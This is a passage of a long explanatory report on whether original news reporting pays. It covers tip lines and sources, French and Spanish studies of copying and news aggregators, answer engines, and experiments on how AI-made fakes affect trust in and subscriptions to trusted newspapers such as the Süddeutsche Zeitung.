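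But no larger outlet followed the story before the election, and Santos won. The *Times* published its article on his invented past in December. Lally had expected the rival candidate, Robert Zimmerman, to take the findings to bigger papers. Zimmerman said many journalists had heard the warnings but said they lacked the staff, time or money to pursue them. Anyone who had tipped off the *Leader* to keep Santos out of Congress would have good reason to try the *Times* next time.

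Marisa Kabas writes a newsletter called *The Handbasket* from her flat in Brooklyn. In January 2025 a source sent her a White House budget office memo freezing federal grants and loans, and she posted it on the social network Bluesky. According to The Alpena News' *The power of independent journalism* (2025), *The Washington Post* published its own story three hours later and credited her. She was anxious during the wait because she thought many people regard news as real only once a major outlet carries it. The administration withdrew the memo two days after the uproar began.

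She told the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) that her sources came from relationships she had built over time in many kinds of work. Her paid subscriptions more than doubled within weeks, from 800 to about 1,700. The same 900 or so subscribers would add less than 0.01 per cent to the Times's 13.76 million. Even if the Times, with its bigger name, had gained a hundred times as many subscribers from the same memo, it would have grown by less than 1 per cent. In the loop, b is probably much larger for a newcomer than for the leader, so exclusives may do more to help small outlets grow than to keep large ones ahead.

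### Does the rest of the press follow?

A source who gives a story to a leading paper may be counting on other outlets to pick it up. Copying hurts the *Courier* commercially, but the inspector wants her story to spread, and a paper that others copy can offer her a larger audience than its own readers.

Researchers call this influence between outlets intermedia agenda-setting. For decades journalists elsewhere took their cues from the *Times* and the *Post*, according to CU Boulder's *Legacy media giants give way to new and partisan outlets in agenda-setting*, which describes research that found this had changed. *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting* (Vargo and Guo, 2017) examined American online media in 2015 and found the two papers more likely to follow partisan websites than to lead them, though outlets' agendas were very similar and influence ran in both directions. *A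 network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (Stern et al., 2020) inferred who influenced whom from articles published in 2016 and found that the pattern depended heavily on the topic.

Other results are more favorable to established newspapers. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) examined media storms, or sudden surges in coverage of one subject, and found a pattern consistent with outlets following one another. Outlets that raters judged unreliable had only weak influence on the rest. Chen, Liu and colleagues found in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections* that outlets of differing credibility and politics still largely agreed on which broad topics to cover.

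Agreement of this kind is hard to interpret. If the *Courier* reports the bridge closure at seven and ten other sites have it by nine, they may be copying the *Courier*, or they may have seen the barriers across the road. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) notes that outlets might follow others because they depend on their coverage, because they imitate prestigious papers, or because they herd, and that a correlation cannot distinguish these explanations because they all predict it.

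A randomised experiment avoids much of this problem because the timing of the stories is random rather than driven by the news. Gary King of Harvard and his former students ran one, and *Study shows even smaller media outlets can have wide impact* (2017) reports that small and medium-sized outlets, some with a circulation of only about 50,000, could have a dramatic effect on the national conversation about major policy issues. The *Leader*'s experience shows that they don't always have that effect, but the experiment is the strongest evidence here on influence. It suggests that a source with a good story does not need the biggest paper in the country to get people talking.

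### What stands behind a tip line

Early in 2025 Hannah Natanson, an education reporter at *The Washington Post*, left her contact details on a Reddit forum for federal workers, many of whom feared for their jobs. By the next morning she had more than 100 requests on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Nieman Reports' *A Tip Line, a Crackdown, and a Chilling Effect* (2026). Each time she published a story, she posted its opening paragraphs on the forum and asked for more tips. The tips led to hundreds of stories, and she shared bylines with more than 130 colleagues.

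Kabas's inbox shows that a lone writer could have received the same messages, but checking them would have been much harder. A tip from the forest service makes more sense to a reporter who has covered the agency for years, and the *Post* had such specialists across the government. Assmann worries that these beats are disappearing. She told Techo that reporters now cover so many subjects that sources have trouble recognising anyone as an expert.

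Secure communication depends more on care than on money. Natanson asked sources to prove who they were with self-deleting photographs, referred to them by agency instead of by name, and kept very few notes. Carelessness by either the reporter or the source can defeat these precautions. Dreyfus and colleagues describe a whistleblower who disguised his voice with a synthesiser but rang from a phone that displayed its number.

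Lawyers cost much more, and a reporter on a sensitive subject may need them at short notice. In January 2026 federal agents searched Natanson's home and took her devices in an investigation of a government contractor accused of leaking. In February a judge barred the Justice Department from searching the devices directly, and the government appealed. In November an appeals court blocked an order that would have made LinkedIn give prosecutors metadata on a group of journalists, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026). The judges called the demand "substantially overbroad" and told the lower court to narrow it. The prosecutors' investigation may concern a Times story about a failed American commando raid in North Korea. Matthew Cole, a freelancer who worked on the story, is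 fighting a separate subpoena for his sources.

Winning in court doesn't necessarily bring sources back. Natanson, who used to get dozens or hundreds of messages on some days, told Nieman Reports that her tip line had "completely dried up" and that she had published no original reporting since 9 January. A famous newspaper can hire good lawyers, but its stories also draw attention from the officials they embarrass.

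Much original reporting begins without a tip, because a reporter is already where something happens. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a 2026 speech, the Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, said that the paper had journalists working in 155 countries and all 50 American states in 2025. It had more than 70 journalists and support staff in Ukraine. Sulzberger was arguing for payment from AI companies, and a reporter's week-long visit counts as much towards the 155 as a permanent bureau does. Even so, very few newspapers could match that reach. This is an economy of scale, but even a rich rival would need years to find the local reporters, interpreters and officials who make a foreign bureau useful.

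### Sources who no longer need the paper

Ministers used to need journalists to make an announcement, and the paper that got the interview had an exclusive. Now they can post the announcement themselves or spend two hours with a friendly podcast host. The Alpena News notes that podcasts played a key role in the 2024 presidential election. Companies can also announce a new product or a change of chief executive directly. A newspaper can still report what was said, but the story isn't exclusive because everyone else can report it too.

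Reporters can leave and take their contacts with them. Oliver Darcy left CNN to break news about the media on his own site, *Status*, and Taylor Lorenz left *The Washington Post* for her own site, *User Mag*. Dreyfus and colleagues found that whistleblowers often target a particular journalist, and a source who trusts the journalist more than the paper will probably follow that journalist to a new outlet.

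Governments can also shut reporters out. Early in 2025 the Pentagon moved the Times, NBC, NPR and Politico out of their workspaces in the building and gave the space to other outlets, three of them right-wing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Times later sued over a rule that journalists there must have a government escort. Officials are unlikely to tell a reporter anything newsworthy while an escort listens. In July 2026 an appeals court temporarily let the rule stand, according to Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*. The judges split two to one and have yet to rule on the merits of the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026).

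Whistleblowers' own doubts about journalism may matter most. Many of Assmann's interviewees thought that journalism had lost some of its power to bring about change, which mattered most to the sources in the study by Dreyfus and colleagues. Many trusted blogs or social media more than traditional outlets. Assmann thinks this reflects a shrewd understanding of how audiences now work as much as mistrust. But her interviewees were looking back on choices they had made years earlier, and those who said they would use another medium next time might not do so.

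Cuts at other newspapers both hurt and help the Times in getting stories. Sulzberger cites estimates that the United States has lost 75 per cent of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers in two decades. The Times has fewer local reports to follow up, but it also has fewer competitors for sources, since an inspector whose town paper has closed has one less place to take her document.

Defenders of established newspapers can reply that people who bypass the press mostly want to announce something, while the most valuable stories come from people who want to expose something. The head of the roads agency can explain the bridge closure on a podcast, but he won't disclose the warning he ignored. Greg Munno, a journalism professor at Syracuse University, told The Alpena News that he doubts there is enough demand for news to support a large number of independent journalists. Kabas herself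 still sees a place for the large outlets and would rather collaborate than compete with them.

The argument is sound, but it applies to a small number of stories. Dreyfus and colleagues note that only a limited share of whistleblowing involves the media, and that many people turn to a journalist only after a manager or a regulator has failed them. Much of what a newspaper prints on an ordinary day comes from officials, companies and public events, and a large readership gives it much less influence over those sources than it used to.

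## Does original reporting pay when rivals copy it within minutes?

Suppose the inspector does give her document to the *Courier*. Two reporters spend six weeks checking it, the paper publishes at seven in the morning, and other sites have the story by nine. Whether the six weeks were worthwhile depends on how many people still read the story in the *Courier*. News sites copied each other freely long before answer engines, and economists have measured how this affected the outlets that broke the news. Their data, from 2009 to 2015, describe this older kind of copying, but they are the best earlier test of whether original reporting can keep its readers.

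### A year of French news

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) covers nearly everything that 86 French news organizations published online in 2013, about 2.55 million documents. These organizations were newspapers, broadcasters, websites and one news agency, Agence France-Presse (AFP), which sells its reports to other outlets. The paper's April 2019 revision has the fullest figures.

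The researchers first had to work out which articles covered the same event. Their program turned each article into a list of its words, giving distinctive words more weight than common ones like "yesterday". It grouped articles with similar lists and stopped adding to a group once a full day passed without a new article. The researchers counted a group as an event if it had more than ten articles from at least two outlets, and they found 25,215 events. Only a third of all documents belonged to an event. Most of the rest came from local dailies, which often covered stories that no other outlet did.

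A second program went through the articles on each event in order of publication and looked for passages of at least 100 characters that matched something published earlier. The rest of each article counted as original.

A second outlet took 169 minutes on average to cover a story, but a few slow cases pull that figure up. Half of the stories appeared at a second outlet within 22 minutes, a quarter within about four minutes, and a tenth in under six seconds. Six seconds is too short to rewrite a story, but many sites posted AFP's dispatches automatically, as their subscriptions allowed. Stories that online-only sites broke took longest to spread, perhaps because other newsrooms wanted a second source before trusting them.

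Only 32.6 per cent of the text in these French news events was original, so each original passage appeared about three times on average. Much of the repeated text came from news agencies rather than rivals, and the original share rises to 69.3 per cent if agency text is left out. Most events also had no single discoverer, because 84.5 per cent began with public information, such as a government announcement or a football match. Only 7 per cent began with an outlet's own reporting, and 1.3 per cent with an investigation.

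Leaving the news agencies aside, only 3.4 per cent of articles that copied a competitor's text named that competitor.

The programs also missed anything that a rival had reworded. Mediapart, an online-only site that broke several of France's biggest political scandals, was among the outlets that others cited most, but not among those they copied most. Cagé and colleagues suggest that rivals had to rewrite its articles because they were so long. The same programs would count an answer engine's two sentences about the Tessel Bridge as entirely original.

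### Did readers go to the original?

A reader who meets a copy on her usual site has to decide whether the original is worth a visit elsewhere. Cagé and colleagues describe that choice with a small model. Let u be what she gains from staying with her usual site, v the average value that readers put on an original story, and c the quality of the copy, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the original). If readers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 2v, then

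Share of readers who switch = 1 − u / (2v × (1 − c))

When u is 0.5 and v is 1, half of the readers switch to the original if the copy is half as good. If the copy is three quarters as good, nobody switches, because even the most interested reader doesn't find the missing quarter worth the trouble. A modest improvement in the copy can therefore make the original outlet lose all of its visitors.

Copies in 2013 were fairly poor. When other outlets copied an article, together they reproduced on average about 24 per cent of its text, usually without the pictures and charts.

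The researchers had daily visitor totals for outlets but no counts for single articles, so they used Facebook and Twitter shares to measure the switching. Among articles about the same event, after adjusting for outlet and date, an article with 50 percentage points more original text had about 40 per cent more Facebook shares and 17 per cent more activity on Twitter. They used records of 17,314 articles that *Le Monde* published in 2017 to estimate readers from shares, and put the gain at 45 per cent more readers. Outlets whose readers also used many other sites gained more from originality, and outlets that rivals copied heavily gained less, as the model predicts.

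Comparing articles about the same event is a good approach because it rules out that the original articles were about bigger news. It doesn't rule out that they were better written or reached readers first. The conversion from shares to readers also relies on data from one newspaper, four years later.

If the *Courier*'s story has 6,000 readers and two word-for-word copies have 2,000 each, the original makes up only a third of the published text but gets 60 per cent of the reading. The French totals are similar.

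| | Original share of text published | Original share of text read |
|---|---|---|
| All repeated text counts as copying | 32.5% | 45.4% to 61.4% |
| Agency text left out | 69.3% | 79.7% to 84.4% |

The low figure in each range comes from assuming that every article on a site had the same number of readers that day, so it reflects only the larger audiences of outlets that did more original work. The high figure comes from assuming that the articles people shared had more readers.

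The low figures are the best evidence on reputation. When the researchers replaced each outlet's daily audience with its average for the whole year, original text still got 45.6 per cent of the reading. Readers evidently went to the sites that did more original work whether or not those sites had something new that day. Reputation would produce this pattern, though a large outlet may also be large for other reasons and able to afford more reporters.

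### The 40 per cent that disappeared

The study's conclusions changed considerably over four years. Using only daily visitor totals, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2016) found that outlets breaking news captured a tiny share of the audience, and called the copying problem "so massive that it needs to be addressed". They then added Facebook shares, and according to the abstract of *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), original content made up 57.8 per cent of online news consumption and reputation appeared to solve about 40 per cent of "the copyright violation problem".

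The 40 per cent figure seems to come from a simple calculation. If readers had picked articles at random, original text would have had 32.6 per cent of the reading. It had 57.8 per cent, which closes 25.2 points of the 67.4-point gap to 100 per cent, or 37 per cent of that gap. The same calculation on the range in the 2019 revision gives 19 to 43 per cent, depending on how shares are converted into readers.

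The most reliable wording is in the 2020 version by Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, published in *The Review of Economic Studies*. Its abstract omits both figures and says that producers of original content "tend to receive more viewers", which mitigates the problem, but that copying may still be a severe threat to the business of news. The most likely reason for the change is that the single number depended so heavily on one way of estimating readers. "Solve" was also too strong, because part of the gain came from readers preferring the fuller article, which has little to do with reputation, and because much of the copied text was agency material that outlets had paid for.

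Extra readers did not necessarily bring in enough money to cover the cost of original reporting. Cagé and colleagues cite a Deloitte study that valued a visit to a European newspaper's site at four to eight euro cents. At that rate, a €100,000 investigation would need 1.25 to 2.5 million extra visits to pay for itself, and the average *Le Monde* article in 2017 had fewer than 20,000 visitors. Original work could pay more where it persuaded people to subscribe, but few French sites other than Mediapart charged readers in 2013.

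### When Google News left Spain

A news aggregator lists other outlets' headlines, usually with a few lines of each story and a link. Publishers feared that readers would skim the list and leave, while aggregators argued that it led people to stories they would otherwise have missed. These claims could be tested in Spain, where Google closed Google News on 16 December 2014 in response to a new law requiring aggregators to pay for the lines they showed. The service returned in June 2022 (Owen, 2022).

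Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used the browsing records of Spaniards who had agreed to share them with Microsoft. They paired 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who had not, matching people who read news in similar ways after Google News closed in Spain. Both groups then had the same means of finding news, so similar reading suggested similar tastes. Any difference in their reading before the closure could therefore be attributed to Google News.

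Before the closure, its users viewed about 10 per cent more pages on publishers' sites than their partners. Large and small outlets fared very differently.

| Effect of Google News on its users' page views | 20 largest outlets | Smaller outlets |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | +2% (could be chance) | +26% |
| Articles | +20% | +45% |
| Home pages | −14% | +5% (could be chance) |

For the largest outlets, Google News moved readers from the home page to single articles and left total traffic roughly unchanged. These outlets still lost out, because the home page is where editors decide what matters and it brought in a large share of advertising revenue. Smaller outlets, which readers might not have thought of visiting, gained a lot of traffic. Athey and colleagues could not tell whether those outlets did their own reporting or mostly copied the larger ones, in which case Google News was sending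 readers to the copies.

Calzada and Gil's *What Do News Aggregators Do* (2016) used visits to whole sites to study the same closure. Its final version found that daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8 to 14 per cent relative to French and Italian outlets, according to INFORMS's *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers to Media Outlet* (2020). Outlets with fewer visits lost more. According to a column on VoxEU, sports and regional outlets were affected most, national ones little and business ones not at all.

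Athey and colleagues treat the similar size of the two results as confirmation, but their 10 per cent applies only to people who used Google News, whereas Calzada and Gil's figure covers everyone who visited the sites. The second figure should therefore be much smaller than the first, unless Google News users did most of the country's online reading. Counting visits rather than pages may partly explain why it isn't, since a reader who arrives from an aggregator often looks at one article and leaves. The studies agree on the direction of the effect and on who lost most.

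Size did not fully protect publishers. When the German publisher Axel Springer withheld extracts of its stories from Google in 2014, visits to its outlets fell by 8 per cent. Its four affected sites lost 40 per cent of their traffic from Google's search results, according to Digiday, and the company soon let Google show the extracts again.

### Seven weeks without the Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency that newspapers and broadcasters own together. During contract talks, Google stopped adding AP articles to Google News for about seven weeks from 23 December 2009, while Yahoo! News kept them. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compares where people went straight after visiting each service.

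When Google News stopped carrying the AP's articles, the odds that someone leaving it went to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28 per cent relative to Yahoo! News. Visits to Google News itself did not drop. The AP's reports had evidently been prompting people to read more on other news sites. When the articles came back under a long-term contract, the odds rose by 96 per cent, although a rise of 39 per cent would have undone the earlier fall. Something else had probably changed by then, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

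Local news sites and sites with a national reputation for quality accounted for the fall. This seems to contradict the Spanish finding that the largest outlets gained nothing overall, but Chiou and Tucker counted only the next site a person visited, so they would have missed readers who no longer opened a newspaper's home page because they had already been to Google News. The large Spanish outlets also gained article readers, but the loss of home page readers offset that gain.

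Google News resembled an answer engine in one respect when it hosted the AP's articles on its own pages, because people could read a whole report there without leaving. Many still went on to a newspaper.

### From copies to answers

| | A rival copies the story | An aggregator lists it | An answer engine uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the reader came | It is her usual site | To see what is new | To have a question answered |
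| What she gets | Part of the text under another name | Usually a headline and a few lines | New sentences, often drawn from several outlets |
| How she reaches the original | She has to look for it | She follows the link | She follows a link, if there is one and she wants more |

The *Courier*'s lead over its rivals still lasts minutes, and copyright still protects its wording but not the facts. The French model also still applies if an AI answer takes the place of a rival's copy. Two correct sentences may be as good as the whole article for a reader who asks only why the bridge closed, in which case c is close to 1 and she has no reason to switch to the *Courier*, however highly she thinks of it. They are a poor substitute if she wants to know who at the roads agency buried the warning, and how.

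An engine can also tailor its copy to each reader. French sites already combined sources, taking text from an average of nearly four earlier documents by other outlets or agencies, but they wrote one article for everybody. An engine can take the cause from the *Courier*, the diversion route from a local site and the agency's reply from a third source, and leave out whatever the woman did not ask about.

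In 2013, readers had to come across the original story before they could switch to it. French people who followed news online used an average of 2.35 outlets a week, so someone who saw a thin version on one site might well find a better one on another, or in a friend's post. An AI answer can end the search before the reader finds the better version, and causal studies of AI Overviews now measure how often this happens. An engine that names its source would at least be more open about where its information came from than the French sites were.

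The aggregators' benefit to publishers seems less likely to carry over to answer engines. It came largely from helping readers discover stories. After Google News closed in Spain, its users there read less breaking news and less about subjects that their favourite outlets covered badly. Someone who asks an answer engine a question already knows what she wants to find out. She can't ask about a two-year-old warning she has never heard of, though a good engine might mention it and give her a reason to read on. The AP result is somewhat encouraging, but those readers were browsing a page full of links to other newspapers.

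Long investigations should keep more of their readers than short factual reports, because a brief AI answer leaves out more of an investigation. But they are the most expensive stories to produce, and they made up very little of the news French outlets covered in 2013.

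## Does AI-made misinformation make a trusted newspaper more valuable?

In early March 2026, days after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, a former French ambassador to Israel shared a video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv. Tens of thousands of people watched it. It was one of hundreds of fakes that people made with AI and spread on X during the conflict, according to *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026).

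Ordinary readers are unlikely to spot by eye a fake that fooled a former ambassador to the country. Defenders of established newspapers see an opportunity here, because people who can't judge a picture themselves need someone to check it for them. The argument depends on how readers come to trust a newspaper and what they do when they start to doubt everything they see.

### How a newspaper earns its name

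*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a newspaper that wants readers to think it accurate. Readers judge the newspaper by what it prints. The model assumes that some newspapers are always right and the rest are sometimes wrong.

Suppose readers are 70 per cent sure that the roads agency maintained the Tessel Bridge properly, and think the *Courier* equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent paper always gets a story like this right, and an ordinary one does so 80 per cent of the time. Readers therefore expect an excellent paper to clear the agency 70 per cent of the time, and an honest ordinary paper to clear it 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 when the agency did its job, plus 0.3 × 0.2 when it didn't and the paper got it wrong).

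| The *Courier* reports that the agency | Excellent paper would print this | Honest ordinary paper would print this | Readers' new estimate that the *Courier* is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| did its job | 70% | 62% | 53% |
| ignored a warning | 30% | 38% | 44% |

The *Courier* therefore loses standing by reporting the ignored warning, even if the report is true. Readers are being reasonable, because a report that contradicts something they have reason to believe is more likely than most to be a mistake. They would be right, for example, to think less of a paper that announced a cheap new source of unlimited energy.

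An ordinary paper that cares about its name then has a reason to hold back unwelcome findings. If readers never learn the truth, Gentzkow and Shapiro's model gives

Share of unwelcome findings misreported = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

where θ is how sure readers are of their belief and π is how often an ordinary paper is right. With θ at 0.7 and π at 0.8, the paper misreports 21 per cent of the findings that its readers would not expect. It does so even though its readers want only the truth. If readers think excellent papers are rare, the paper itself would earn more if something forced it to print what it found.

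A survey cited by Gentzkow and Shapiro fits this account. Nearly 30 per cent of American conservatives, but under 15 per cent of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20 per cent for conservatives and over 35 per cent for liberals. But people who simply enjoy news they agree with would give the same answers, so the survey cannot show that readers reason as the model assumes.

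Newspapers feel less pressure to please readers who are likely to find out what really happened. In the model, a paper that turns out to be wrong can no longer be thought excellent, so even an ordinary paper prints what it finds when the risk of exposure is high enough. Weather forecasts show little bias, and local sports columnists do not overrate their home teams much, because readers can see the weather and the score for themselves. A rival newspaper can provide the same check by exposing a false report.

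Being caught publishing false stories does less lasting damage to a real newspaper than to one in the model. In 2003 *The New York Times* found that one of its reporters, Jayson Blair, had invented comments and scenes, and its two top editors resigned. A former chief executive of Tupperware said that a media company "has nothing else to sell" but its credibility. The paper still has millions of subscribers today, so readers seem to be somewhat forgiving of a newspaper with a long record.

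AI fakes could make it harder for readers to check a newspaper's reporting. Someone who doubted the *Courier*'s account of the bridge used to be able to look at a driver's video of the cables. If she can no longer tell whether the video is real, she has less independent evidence of the paper's errors and falls back on what she already believed. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, papers would then be under more pressure to confirm their readers' beliefs, and could keep their readers' trust while becoming less reliable.

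### Low trust in the news, high trust in one paper

The polling company Gallup asks Americans whether they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Between 68 and 72 per cent expressed confidence in the 1970s, 53 per cent in 1997 and a record low of 28 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*. The figure rose to about a third in 2026, and Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. Republicans' confidence is still far lower than Democrats', at 22 per cent compared with 50 per cent (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*).

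Oxford's Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 report and found that 37 per cent trusted the news, the lowest share in ten years. Trust fell in 29 of those markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

Much of the fall in Americans' trust in the news happened before the internet mattered, let alone AI. The polls also measure trust in the news in general, and a person can distrust "the media" while believing the paper she reads every morning. For example, readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the Munich newspaper that received the Panama Papers, gave it 2.91 out of 3 for trust in a 2025 survey. They gave the tabloid *Bild* 0.82 and X 0.25. Falling trust in everything else might make such a paper's name worth more to them.

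### A model in which every source gets worse

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) models how AI-made misinformation could make a trusted newspaper more valuable. Readers want accurate information, so demand for an outlet falls as its reports become noisier, meaning that they tend to be further from the truth. AI fakes would add the same noise, Δ, to every outlet, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out by checking, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

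Suppose the *Courier* starts with noise of 1, a less careful rival starts with 2, and Δ is 3. If α is 0.3, the *Courier*'s noise rises to 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 and the rival's rises to 2 + 3 = 5. Readers are right to trust the *Courier* less than before, but its lead over the rival has grown from 1 to 3.1.

The size of the gain depends heavily on α.

| | *Courier*'s noise | Rival's noise | Difference | Rival's noise ÷ *Courier*'s |
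|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| After, α = 0.3 | 1.9 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| After, α = 0.6 | 2.8 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| After, α = 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Any α below 1 widens the difference, but the ratio improves only if α is below 0.5. The ratio matters to someone who reads both papers and weights each by its accuracy. She would put 67 per cent of her weight on the *Courier* before the fakes. Afterwards, she would put 72 per cent on it if α were 0.3, but only 64 per cent if α were 0.6. A paper that catches only a few more fakes than its rivals could therefore lose influence with its most careful readers.

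A reader may also give up on news altogether. If she thinks a paper with noise above 1.5 isn't worth her time, the *Courier* loses her at 1.9, however bad the rival has become. The argument that fakes help trusted newspapers assumes that people still want news and have to get it from somewhere.

In an extension of the model, outlets decide how much to spend on keeping α low, and better outlets spend more. Size probably matters too, since verification also has economies of scale.

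### The quiz

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* sold about 260,000 printed copies a day in 2024 and had 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025 it emailed subscribers and showed a pop-up window to 1 per cent of visitors to its site, inviting them to take a short quiz. Campante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results in July 2026 under the same title as the 2025 paper. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

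A computer randomly assigned the 17,199 quiz takers to two groups. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether the left one, the right one, both or neither was AI-generated. The control group saw similar pairs, all of them real, and had to say which countries the pictures came from. Both quizzes took about four minutes, so any later difference between the groups should come from trying to spot AI-generated pictures rather than from taking a quiz.

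People got 28 per cent of the answers right on the AI quiz, hardly better than the 25 per cent they would have got by guessing, and only 207 of them got all three right. The control group got 88 per cent right.

Everyone then answered questions about misinformation and trust. For about 6,000 people, the researchers could also follow visits to the newspaper's site and subscriptions.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz, compared with the control quiz |
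|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation (0 to 6) | +0.22 points, from a level of about 5.5 |
| Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (0 to 3) | −0.02 points, from a level of about 2.9 |
| What people said they would pay for the paper | No detectable change |
| Daily visits over the next three days | +2.5% |
| Still subscribing after five months | +1.1 percentage points |

Concern rose by 0.31 standard deviations, a large effect for a four-minute quiz. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually vary.

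The fall in trust is 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in the 2026 slides of the same research. The slides measure the fall for each outlet or platform separately. Averaging the six answers into one index gives a fall of about 0.09, which probably explains the 2025 figure. The average varies less from person to person than a single answer does, so the same fall in points is larger when measured in standard deviations. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much trust a single newspaper loses.

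Trust in *Bild*, Instagram and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about the same amount when measured in standard deviations. In points, it fell by 0.05 for *Bild* and Instagram and by 0.02 for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The smaller fall looks like the protection that α describes, but readers' answers about *Bild* and Instagram also varied much more. The survey does not show whether readers thought their own paper was better at keeping fakes out.

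In another extension of the model, trustworthy outlets can raise their prices as fakes spread. The answers about payment do not support this. The average was about 21 in both groups, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 1.5 per cent.

### Who read more, and who stayed

The 2.5 per cent rise in visits came to about one extra visit a day for every nine people. It faded, and from the sixth day the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance. Only heavy readers, who already made more than 11 visits a day, came more often. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not change their habits. The researchers' registered plan, Campante's *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), included the comparison of heavy and light readers, so they did not pick out this pattern after seeing the results.

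The extra reading may have been useful. People who had read little about politics before visited more stories on politics and the economy, but not more sports pages. Demand for articles about AI did not rise, so readers seem to have been looking for reliable news in general. The plan did not mention a split by political interest, so the finding based on that split is more tentative.

Retention is worth far more to a newspaper than three days of extra visits. After five months the control group had lost roughly 4 per cent of its subscribers and the treatment group about 3 per cent, so the quiz cut cancellations by nearly a third. Campante and colleagues estimate that this is worth €456,000 a year in subscriptions, which would pay for five reporters if each costs €90,000 a year.

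Those percentages correspond to few people. Of the 6,158 subscribers in this part of the study, about 90 cancelled in the treatment group, compared with about 125 in the control group. The data are consistent with a true effect between about 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. Because the result depends on a difference of some 35 cancellations at one newspaper, it should be replicated before anyone bases a business on it.

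It is also unclear why these subscribers stayed. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust, though the survey was large enough to detect a lasting rise in concern as big as the original one. Worry about fakes might have lasted through the summer and disappeared by winter, or it might have disappeared within weeks, as the extra visits did. If it disappeared within weeks, something else kept those subscribers, perhaps gratitude to the newspaper for showing them something useful.

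The same researchers ran a larger experiment in September 2025, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). They planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups. One would be emailed an article with a quiz on spotting deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos), another an ordinary story, and the third nothing. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither the registry nor the July 2026 slides report results.

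Even this trial may not be conclusive. If only one subscriber in ten takes the quiz, a gain of 1.1 points among those who do shrinks to 0.11 across the whole group, which is hard to distinguish from chance even with 50,000 people in each group. The trial also cannot show whether fear of fakes wins new readers, because it includes only subscribers. The first experiment provides little evidence on this either, since 94 per cent of its quiz-takers already subscribed.

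### When readers doubt a real photograph

A reader who worries about fakes may also start to suspect her own newspaper. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Afterwards, people were more inclined to call online news false, including genuine reporting, but they were no better at telling true stories from false ones.

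In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) studied how such suspicion hurts an outlet. They had 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a site that publishes articles by academics. Some saw the original news-agency photograph and others saw an AI-generated picture of the same scene, with or without a line giving its source. Readers could then ask for the site's newsletter, and afterwards they had to say whether the picture was AI-generated.

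| Picture | Readers who thought it was AI-generated | Readers who asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real, with the agency's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the readers who saw the real photograph took it for a fake, and the agency's credit barely helped. Readers had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, but that is still a problem for a newspaper that has paid a photographer to go to the scene.

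The type of picture made no detectable difference to how many people wanted the newsletter, but those who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for it. They also rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy. Both patterns held even when the photograph was real, so by this measure a newspaper can lose trust and sign-ups when readers wrongly believe its pictures are AI-generated.

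The 10-point gap probably overstates the harm. Adena and colleagues assigned the pictures at random but could not assign beliefs, and readers who already disliked the article may have been more likely to call its photograph fake. To address this, they used the AI label, which pushed a random group of readers towards thinking the picture was artificial. In that test, thinking so still lowered readers' opinion of the site, but the newsletter result was too imprecise to establish an effect.

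The British and German results are compatible. The German quiz made people worry about pictures in general, and they turned to a paper they already trusted almost completely. The British readers doubted a picture in the outlet itself, and many may have had no strong opinion of that outlet beforehand. In the German model, a newspaper benefits from fakes only while its readers believe that its α is low, and each picture they suspect raises their estimate of α. Adena and colleagues expect that the effect may vary with an outlet's reputation.

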